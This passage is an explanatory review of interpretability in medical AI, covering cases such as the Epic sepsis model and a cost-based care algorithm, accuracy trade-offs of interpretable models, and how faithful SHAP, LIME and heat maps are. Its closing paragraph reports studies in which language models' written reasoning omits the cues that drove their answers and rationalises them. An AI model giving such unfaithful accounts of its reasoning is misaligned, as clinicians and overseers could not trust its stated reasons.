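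The Epic model was opaque because it was secret, not because it was complex. It was a form of logistic regression, and anyone with the list of its inputs could have seen that antibiotics were among them and questioned it. Its successor combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow, but it works better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one had 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90.

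Epic had corrected earlier faults in the method and let each hospital tune the new model to its own patients. These changes seem to have mattered more than whether a person could follow the calculation. Most of the new model's alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

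### Cost as a stand-in for need

US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

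The program did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

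Accuracy tests did not reveal the error, because the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Validating it against costs at any other hospital with the same inequality would probably have given the same reassuring result. Explanations of individual scores might not have helped either, since a list of past illnesses and hospital stays would have looked like a sensible reason for a high score. The best clue was that the program predicted cost, a fact that any general explanation should include. But predicting cost was standard throughout the industry, and few people seem to have found it alarming until researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores.

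Review by doctors corrected little of the error. Doctors helped decide which patients joined the programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

### Audits of newer models

Developers build many recent medical models by adapting a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, so a shortcut in the foundation model could affect many products. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models for images of tissue samples. Hospitals stain tissue in slightly different ways, and all ten models strongly encoded where an image came from. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could identify the medical centre from a model's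 internal representation of an image with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the models tested.

A model may encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis, so these figures alone don't prove that the models rely on a shortcut. But the audit also found that when the models confused types of cancer, they did so specifically because the images resembled others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later audit of 20 models, which found that none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better.

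A model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays can also score well by spotting the chest drain, a tube doctors often insert to treat the condition. That is useless in practice, because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays together with written reports, and all six did worse on images without drains.

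Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a model of this kind, by training simple classifiers on the output of its inner layers. The gap was much smaller here, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. The pattern of confidence across the layers was consistent with the model using drains as a shortcut, but the evidence is weak. Of the five images the researchers examined closely, three were labeled "no drain" but showed one. Labeling errors like these make an audit of subgroups less reliable.

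Other audits compare groups of patients. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested foundation models on five chest X-ray collections from around the world. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and more often still in Black women. A single AUC for all patients would not have shown this.

### Which checks found the errors

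The table sets each case against four means of discovery. A dash means that the check played no reported part.

| Case | Reading the model's structure | Per-decision explanation | External validation | Subgroup audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and asthma | Found the error, in a readable model trained on the same data | – | – | – |
| Covid-19 X-rays | – | Helped to identify the cause | Revealed the loss of performance | – |
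| First Epic sepsis model | – | – | Revealed the low accuracy | Splitting predictions by time suggested the cause |
| Cost as a stand-in for need | – | – | – | Found the error |
| Tissue-image foundation models | Tests of internal representations found traces of the hospital | – | – | Linked errors to images from the same centre |
| Chest drains | Tests of inner layers gave weak signs in MedCLIP | – | – | Found lower performance without drains |
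| Missed disease in marginalised groups | – | – | – | Found the error |

Researchers found most of these errors by comparing a model's results across hospitals or groups, which they could do without understanding how the model worked. The asthma case is an important exception, because the model's predictions were correct for the patients in the data and only reading the rules showed the danger. Explanations of individual decisions did not give the first warning in any of these cases, but they helped in the Covid study once researchers knew something was wrong, because a developer who knows the cause of an error has a better chance of fixing it.

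These cases can't establish which check is best, because each is known only through a check that succeeded. An error that escaped all four checks would not appear in the table. Access also differed between cases. Outsiders could not read the Epic model, so they could not have found its errors that way, while Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to a commercial program's inputs, scores and outcomes. Famous cases also don't show how often each check finds nothing or raises a false alarm about a sound model.

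These cases are also poor evidence that interpretable models make fewer errors. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, and simple models failed on the Covid images along with complex ones. A fairer comparison would plant known faults in many simple and complex models and give the people using each check the same access and time to find them.

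## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

Interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as black-box models on tables of clinical measurements, but they were clearly less accurate in a comparison on mammograms. For many other diagnostic tasks, nobody has made a fair comparison. The size of the gap matters because Alex London's argument for opaque models depends on their being more accurate. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, report that critics such as Christian Herzog think accuracy alone cannot justify trust. They add that some interpretable models have matched the best black-box models, in which case choosing the interpretable model would not reduce accuracy.

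### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start when a decision can seriously harm someone. A post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced the whole computation would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

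Rudin also illustrates practical problems with black-box models using COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and judges who don't know that can't correct for it. A doctor who knows something missing from a patient's record has the same difficulty with an opaque risk score. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of assessments will contain a mistake. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

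Being able to read a model can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from a model anyone can copy. But Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. That experience came largely from criminal justice, credit, electricity and healthcare data whose individual entries were meaningful, so it is weaker evidence about images such as mammograms.

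### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

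R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that people will accept. If the best model misdiagnoses 12% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that misdiagnoses at most 13%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

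A larger ratio of good models to all models makes it more likely that at least one simple model is good. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and that the simple models are a random sample of 526 of them. The chance that the sample contains no good model is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models for that chance to be as low.

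In practice, simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result that replaces this assumption with two others. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ. The second is that moving a distance δ from one model to another changes the error by at most Kδ, for some constant K. A simple model within δ of the best model then has an error of at most L(f̂) + Kδ, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever Kδ is no larger than θ. If the set is large enough to hold several well-separated groups of models, it contains several simple ones.

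*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why medical data might often meet these conditions. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and this randomness, or noise, limits how well any model can predict. It also makes complex models more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data, so developers have to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well.

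Developers can't usually measure the Rashomon set directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb based on running several very different algorithms, such as logistic regression, neural networks and combinations of decision trees. If the results are similar, the set is probably large and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

### When the argument fails

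The argument is weaker for problems with little noise. Rudin's example is recognising objects in photographs, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Very complex networks dominate such problems, and there may be few equally good alternatives. Medical imaging includes both kinds of problem. A scan is nearly enough to determine whether it shows a large tumour, but not to predict whether a healthy woman will develop cancer within five years.

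Noisy data does not guarantee that some simple model will be nearly as accurate as the best complex one. The data in the earlier example of 2,000 faint mammogram features were noisy, since even the full model ranked some healthy women above women with cancer, yet no ten-feature model came close to its accuracy.

Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be a very hard computing problem. Developers also can't check all the conditions, because some concern future patients rather than the training data. And a loss of accuracy within the tolerance θ may still matter to patients, even if θ is only one percentage point.

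### How the main interpretable designs work

A sparse score gives whole-number points for a few factors. Doctors have long made such scores by hand, but an algorithm can search for the best one by minimising

average error + λ × number of factors used

while allowing only whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10, as points. If the error is the share of wrong predictions and λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a factor only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and uses three facts about earlier arrests. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

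An additive model can follow the data more closely than a simple linear model. It has the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each function depends on one factor and can have any shape. Risk might stay flat until age 50, climb steeply and then level off, whereas a linear model would add the same amount for every year. For an invented pneumonia patient, the baseline might be −3, with +1.2 for age, +0.9 for breathing rate and +0.4 for a blood test. The total of −0.5 corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. A doctor can see what each factor contributed by looking at its graph. The later pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues was additive.

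Images need a different approach, because a single pixel has no meaning. A prototype network learns typical image patches during training and compares new images with them. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes one such network, PIP-Net, as a kind of scoring sheet. For each prototype k, the network keeps only s_k, the strongest match anywhere in the image. The score for a diagnosis c is the sum of w_ck × s_k over all prototypes, where the weights w_ck are never negative. One version for chest X-rays had 768 prototypes. A radiologist can see how much each patch contributed to the score, but a deep neural network still computes how similar two patches are, and nobody can fully follow that step.

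A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. A neural network first estimates the presence of named findings, such as a mass, an irregular edge or calcium deposits. A second, simpler model then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. If the "mass" is only a fold of skin, the radiologist can set that finding to zero and see the new result. Developers need training images with these findings labelled, and the first stage remains opaque. The design also loses any useful pattern outside the named findings, unless the estimate for a named finding happens to encode it. In that case, the explanation is misleading.

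A person can check the whole calculation behind a sparse score, but only the last part of the calculation in the two image designs.

### Tables of clinical data

Rudin reports that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful variables, once developers have prepared the data properly. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, an additive model was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize, even though the organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations. In *Improving Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues took the ten most predictive factors in a dataset and kept the five that people found easiest to understand. Accuracy remained high, but the tasks were predicting which customers would leave a telephone company and which people smoked, where errors matter less than in diagnosis.

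How much accuracy is lost depends on the type of simple model. In the 1990s pneumonia project, logistic regression was much less accurate than neural networks. Rudin would say that logistic regression is too simple because it treats the effect of age as a straight line, and that a fair test should use additive models or fully optimised decision trees.

### The kidney-allocation study

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, measured the loss of accuracy in detail on a large set of medical records. The task was to decide how to offer donated kidneys, not to diagnose disease. US rules require staff to offer each kidney to patients' hospitals in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted, often because it took too long to find a hospital that would accept them. Staff can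 offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but this is unfair to the patients passed over.

The researchers trained models on 100,674 kidneys to predict whether each would be accepted within its first 100 offers, and tested them on another 21,574. The black box was XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The interpretable system combined a single decision tree with 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees.

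Pollack and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and a penalty of 0.5 to diverting one that would have been accepted early anyway. If the probability of early acceptance is p, keeping the kidney in sequence has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and diverting it has an expected penalty of 0.5p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds. The tree or the rules could decide a case only if the whole 99% confidence interval for p lay on one side of two-thirds. If both were uncertain, or if they disagreed, the system passed the case to XGBoost, which stood in for a human expert.

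The interpretable rules settled 93.5% of cases. Accuracy fell from 81.5% with XGBoost alone to 80.2% with the combined system, and the average cost rose from 0.131 to 0.143, an increase of 9.1%. The table shows where the extra cost arose (the researchers calculated the increases from unrounded costs).

| Kidneys | Share of test set | Cost with XGBoost | Cost with combined system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
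| Tree and rules both certain, and agreed | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
| Only the tree certain | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
| Only the rules certain | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| Passed to XGBoost | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 | None |

About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which either the tree or the rules, but not both, gave a definite answer. Passing these kidneys to an expert as well might remove much of that cost, but the expert would then decide about one case in five instead of one in fifteen. Hard cases were most common among kidneys of medium quality.

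The better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste make the 9.1% rise in an abstract cost easier to picture. Of 2,738 such kidneys in the test set, XGBoost would have marked 2,079 for faster placement and the combined system 1,920, or 159 fewer. Faster placement would not have guaranteed a transplant for any of those 159.

The study may overstate how much accuracy interpretable models give up, because its decision tree came from CART, a method from 1984. Rudin criticises CART for choosing each split without looking for the best tree overall. CART alone reached an accuracy of 78.8%. A modern optimised tree or an additive model might have done better, but the study did not test one. The study also makes the loss look smaller than it would be for a fully interpretable system, because XGBoost, a black-box model, made the decision in 6.5% of cases. The system's 113 active rules would not fit on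 an index card, which is Rudin's standard for a simple model.

Readable rules also had a benefit that the accuracy comparison leaves out. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules with medical publications. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned kidneys with signs of acute injury, which hospitals had tended to refuse even though recent studies suggest that such kidneys need not do worse after transplant. XGBoost was trained on the same records and may reproduce the same pattern, but it has no list of rules to check for it. Doctors have not yet confirmed the agent's advice. The models were scored on whether they matched hospitals' past decisions, not on how patients fared, so if the advice is right, some of the "errors" in the study were better decisions than those in the records.

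### Mammograms and other images

Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) investigated what Mirai relied on by replacing the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, so that the two sides matched exactly. Mirai then gave low risk scores even to women with visible lesions, so it was evidently relying on differences between the breasts.

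AsymMirai bases its score only on differences between the left and right breasts. A neural network converts each image into a grid of features, as in Mirai. AsymMirai then compares the two breasts at each location and finds the area where they differ most. It does this for both standard viewing angles and averages the two results. A radiologist can see the exact area that produced the score, but not why the network's features differ there.

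| Risk period | AUC of AsymMirai | AUC of Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Donnelly and colleagues call the models' performance similar, but all three differences are statistically significant. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a fall from 0.71 to 0.66 loses almost a quarter of Mirai's advantage over chance. The comparison may have favoured AsymMirai, because its developers took their training and test mammograms from the same collection, while Mirai was developed elsewhere. Rudin is one of the paper's senior authors, so the gap did not come from a lack of effort or expertise in building the interpretable model.

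A difference of 0.05 is large in this field. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study of a different group of women, in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a conventional model based on personal risk factors. An interpretable model that scored 0.05 lower than Mirai would have kept little of the gain from using images. But moving to a new population can affect accuracy as much. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found that Mirai scored only 0.63 on a measure similar to the AUC in Mexican women. A hospital would do well to test both kinds of model on its own patients before giving much weight to the published gap.

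AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, among 183 women for whom it had marked nearly the same area in successive screenings. The result comes from a later analysis of a small group and needs confirmation. If it holds up, radiologists could use this consistency to judge when to trust the model, which would be useful even if its average score is lower.

The gap could also change as the underlying networks improve. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, rebuilt both Mirai and AsymMirai around a newer network trained on 821,326 mammograms, because they considered the original one too limited. Using the same network in both models is a good way to isolate how much accuracy the interpretable part gives up. However, Ghosh and colleagues also trained both new versions to imitate the original Mirai's scores, so they could repeat its mistakes.

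Prototype networks have had better results. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, reports that several of them matched black boxes on their own benchmarks, though they were more complicated to design and train. Because those benchmarks differ, the results can't show that a prototype network would match Mirai.

### What three points of sensitivity would cost

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. An opaque model with 85% sensitivity flags 510 of the cancers, and an interpretable one with 82% sensitivity flags 492, which is 18 fewer. If the hospital recalls only the women the model flags, using the interpretable model means that 18 more women with cancer are not recalled.

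A radiologist may reject a correct flag, as the German screening study suggests. Suppose radiologists accept 80% of the opaque model's correct flags, and the programme finds a cancer only if the model flags it and the radiologist accepts the flag.

| Model | Cancers flagged | Correct flags accepted | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 510 | 80% | 408 |
| Interpretable, with no change in acceptance | 492 | 80% | 394 |
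| Interpretable, with better use by radiologists | 492 | 85% | 418 |

The interpretable model correctly flags 492 cancers. If radiologists accept about 83% of those flags, the programme finds 408 cancers, the same number as with the opaque model. If they accept 85%, it finds ten more, even though the interpretable model is less accurate by itself.

This helps only if the reasons make radiologists better at telling correct flags from false ones. With a specificity of 95%, either model would also flag 4,970 healthy women. If radiologists accepted 20% of these false flags, they would recall 994 of the women. If the reasons made every flag more persuasive and radiologists accepted 25%, they would recall about 1,243. But reasons could also help them reject false flags. AsymMirai gave some healthy women high scores because of a breast implant or poor positioning, and a radiologist could see from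 the marked area what had gone wrong. Only trials with clinicians can establish which effect is larger.

### Where the trade-off is real, small or unmeasured

Interpretable models are less accurate at predicting breast cancer risk from mammograms, at least among the models compared so far. The same is probably true wherever accuracy depends on many faint patterns that nobody has named. For tables of meaningful measurements, the loss is usually small if developers use a good interpretable method, but the kidney study shows that a loss that is small on average can be much larger for the hardest cases.

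There is little evidence for other tasks. *Deep Prototype Learning* found that 17 of 22 classification studies offered explanations based on parts of images or similar cases, but none of 27 segmentation studies (outlining an organ or tumour) did. The survey recommends comparing interpretable and opaque versions that use the same underlying network and training labels, then running tests with people who read the images. Systems such as MAI-DxO, which diagnose through a conversation, have no obvious interpretable equivalent to compare them with.

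Rudin has proposed two rules that would encourage developers to compare black boxes with interpretable models. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule would suit medicine better for now, because it would produce the comparisons that a ban depends on, which mostly don't exist.

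## How is a single prediction explained, and is the explanation true to the model?

A hospital that keeps an opaque model can explain a single prediction in several ways. It can divide the model's score among the facts about the patient, fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one for similar patients, search for a small change that would alter the result, or colour the parts of an image that affected the score most. These methods measure different things, so two of them can disagree about a patient even when both are correct. Language models can also write out their reasoning. Heat maps and written reasoning have both done badly in some tests of whether they reflect how the model reached its prediction, but those tests are also flawed.

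### Dividing a score among the facts

Suppose a model gives a woman with pneumonia a 40% risk of death, while the average for all patients is 10%. Shapley values, an idea from the mathematics of cooperative games, share out the 30-point difference among the facts about her. Developers often calculate them with a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The value for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

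Here n is the number of factors, and the sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out i. |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only those factors. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when factor i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors.

In this invented case the factors are age, breathing rate and a blood test. The average prediction is 10% with no factors, 16% with age alone, 19% with breathing rate alone and 13% with the blood test alone. It is 31% with age and breathing rate, 19% with age and the blood test, 22% with breathing rate and the blood test, and 40% with all three.

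| Order of adding the factors | Points from age | Points from breathing rate | Points from blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, breathing, blood | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Age, blood, breathing | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| Breathing, age, blood | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Breathing, blood, age | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Blood, age, breathing | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| Blood, breathing, age | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **11** | **14** | **5** |

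The three values add up to 30 points because Shapley values always sum to the total change being explained. But they don't show how the factors interact. Age adds only 6 points alone, and 18 once the model has the other two factors. A different model that always added 11 points for her age, 14 for her breathing rate and 5 for her blood test would have the same Shapley values for this woman, yet with her age alone it would predict 21% instead of 16%.

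Calculating v(S) also requires filling in the missing factors, usually with values from other patients. This can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, for whom the model's predictions may be meaningless. The number of sets doubles with each extra factor and passes a million at 20 factors, so software normally estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

### A simple model fitted around one patient

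LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of a patient's record and runs each one through the opaque model. It then fits a short formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If f is the opaque model and g the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) measures how close it is to the real patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the explanation. For an image, LIME hides different patches instead of changing entries in a record.

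The result depends on how close the copies are to the real patient. Suppose a patient's risk in per cent is the square of a blood marker that runs from 0 to 10, and this patient's marker is 3. Copies near 3 give a line that rises by about 6 points per unit of the marker. Copies spread evenly over the whole range, with equal weights, give a line that rises by 10. Both numbers describe the model correctly over some range, but a doctor who sees only one of them can't tell which range it covers. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that changing a few pixels of an image may also produce a very different explanation, for reasons that even experts can't identify.

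### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the output. If the hospital admits pneumonia patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the explanation for the woman might be that her predicted risk would have been 29% at 22 breaths a minute instead of 30. The software searches for the altered record x′ closest to the real record x among those on the other side of the threshold.

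A counterfactual is faithful in the narrow sense that the model does respond as described, which anyone with access to the model can check by entering the altered record. But a prediction seldom has only one counterfactual. A better blood test result might also have brought the risk below 30%, and which change counts as smaller depends on how the software compares a change in breathing rate with a change in the blood test result. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the disease, so a sedative that slowed the woman's breathing would lower her score without treating her pneumonia.

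Images are harder to alter sensibly. To find out how the network would have scored a mammogram without a suspicious patch, the software has to replace the patch with generated normal tissue, which may itself affect the score.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM, one of the most common ways to make a heat map, uses the network's last image-processing layer. That layer contains many coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

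map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a spot where their values are 8 and 5 gets 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, and the software colours it. A spot where the values are 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the software sets to zero, so the spot stays blank. The software then enlarges the map to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top, as *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes. The grids are often only seven by seven, so the map can't outline a small nodule.

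Even a perfectly faithful heat map would leave much unexplained. Hatherley and colleagues quote Cynthia Rudin's complaint that these maps explain only which parts of an image the network uses.

### Does the map change when the network does?

A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. It also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images, so their heat maps should have differed from those of a properly trained network.

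Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. A third method, Integrated Gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone judging by eye could have taken the map for an explanation, even though the signs of the underlying numbers had changed.

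Later work has cast doubt on the 2018 randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise gets an excellent score, because the test rewards any map that changes. They also showed that randomising a layer can leave much of a network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they hid parts of the image instead, Guided Backpropagation did better than the simple gradient maps that had beaten it in the randomisation test. Several of these researchers had helped to develop another method that scores poorly on randomisation. Passing the 2018 test is therefore weak evidence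 that a map is faithful, and failing it doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful.

In a newer experiment relevant to the search for shortcuts, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a faint watermark to some of the photographs. In one version the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first version used the shortcut, as shown by the fall in their AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

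All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark, almost as strongly for networks trained on images where it was uninformative or absent as for those trained where it was informative. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. If the same is true of medical images, a bright spot over a chest drain doesn't show that the network relies on drains. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem in their Covid study by swapping the side markers and measuring how the predictions changed. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so their result may not apply to it.

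### Do maps mark what radiologists mark?

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of heat map with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around ten findings. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines, to show how closely human experts agree. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but its maps overlapped with the reference outlines about a quarter less than the second group's did, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes, or appeared several times in an image. But for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM matched the reference outlines better than the second group did.

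The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.97, yet the heat map's hottest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the map was wrong, or it correctly showed that the network was using a shortcut and recognising the devices from something else in the image. This comparison can't distinguish the two. A high score wouldn't prove that a map was faithful either, because an unfaithful map could happen to highlight the lesion or device.

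Researchers have to change the image and watch the output to separate these possibilities. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about an image. Such a model's "attention", a record of which parts of the input it draws on, often serves as a heat map. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided chest X-rays into 256 squares, covered each square in turn, and recorded how the answer shifted. In Google's MedGemma, the correlation between attention and the squares' real effect was −0.10 in one collection of images and +0.06 in a second, so the heat map gave almost no information about which areas mattered.

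Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with and without the image 99.1% of the time, so any heat map of its attention would be misleading. Grad-CAM maps of two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' markings significantly better than chance, although only about a fifth of the colour in one classifier's maps fell inside the markings.

### When explanations and tests disagree

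Covering parts of an image seems the most direct test of a heat map, but the result depends on what covers them. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed regions of breast MRI scans in the order that each of seven kinds of map ranked them, and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. A lower average confidence means a more faithful map. When they blocked the regions inside the network itself, the best maps scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. When they painted the regions black, the best map scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355, so the maps looked nearly useless. The network had never been trained on scans with black squares, and its confidence probably fell wherever they were. The top two methods also swapped places depending on the filling. (The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking might differ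 for a better one.)

Different heat-map methods can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's maps before and after the last phase of training, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means they coloured the same area.

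| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations are the most stable when they are generated with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201's are the most stable with Grad-CAM++. A company could therefore choose whichever method made its product look more stable. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method. But the study doesn't show which method is more faithful to the model, because training changes a network and a faithful map may have to change with it.

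*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, compared maps from Grad-CAM and another method, XRAI, for ten chest X-rays. The two methods mostly marked similar regions, with occasional differences in extent and intensity. Disagreement still seems to be common in practice. Elangovan and Ting did not compare two methods' maps of the same image, but they cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction, with no standard way to choose between them.

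### Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map. But the model generates those sentences the same way as any other text, and they may leave out what determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) traces the evidence for this to 2023 experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who steered models' answers with cues that the written explanations never mentioned. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalise their answers without a planted cue, though some do this far more often than others.

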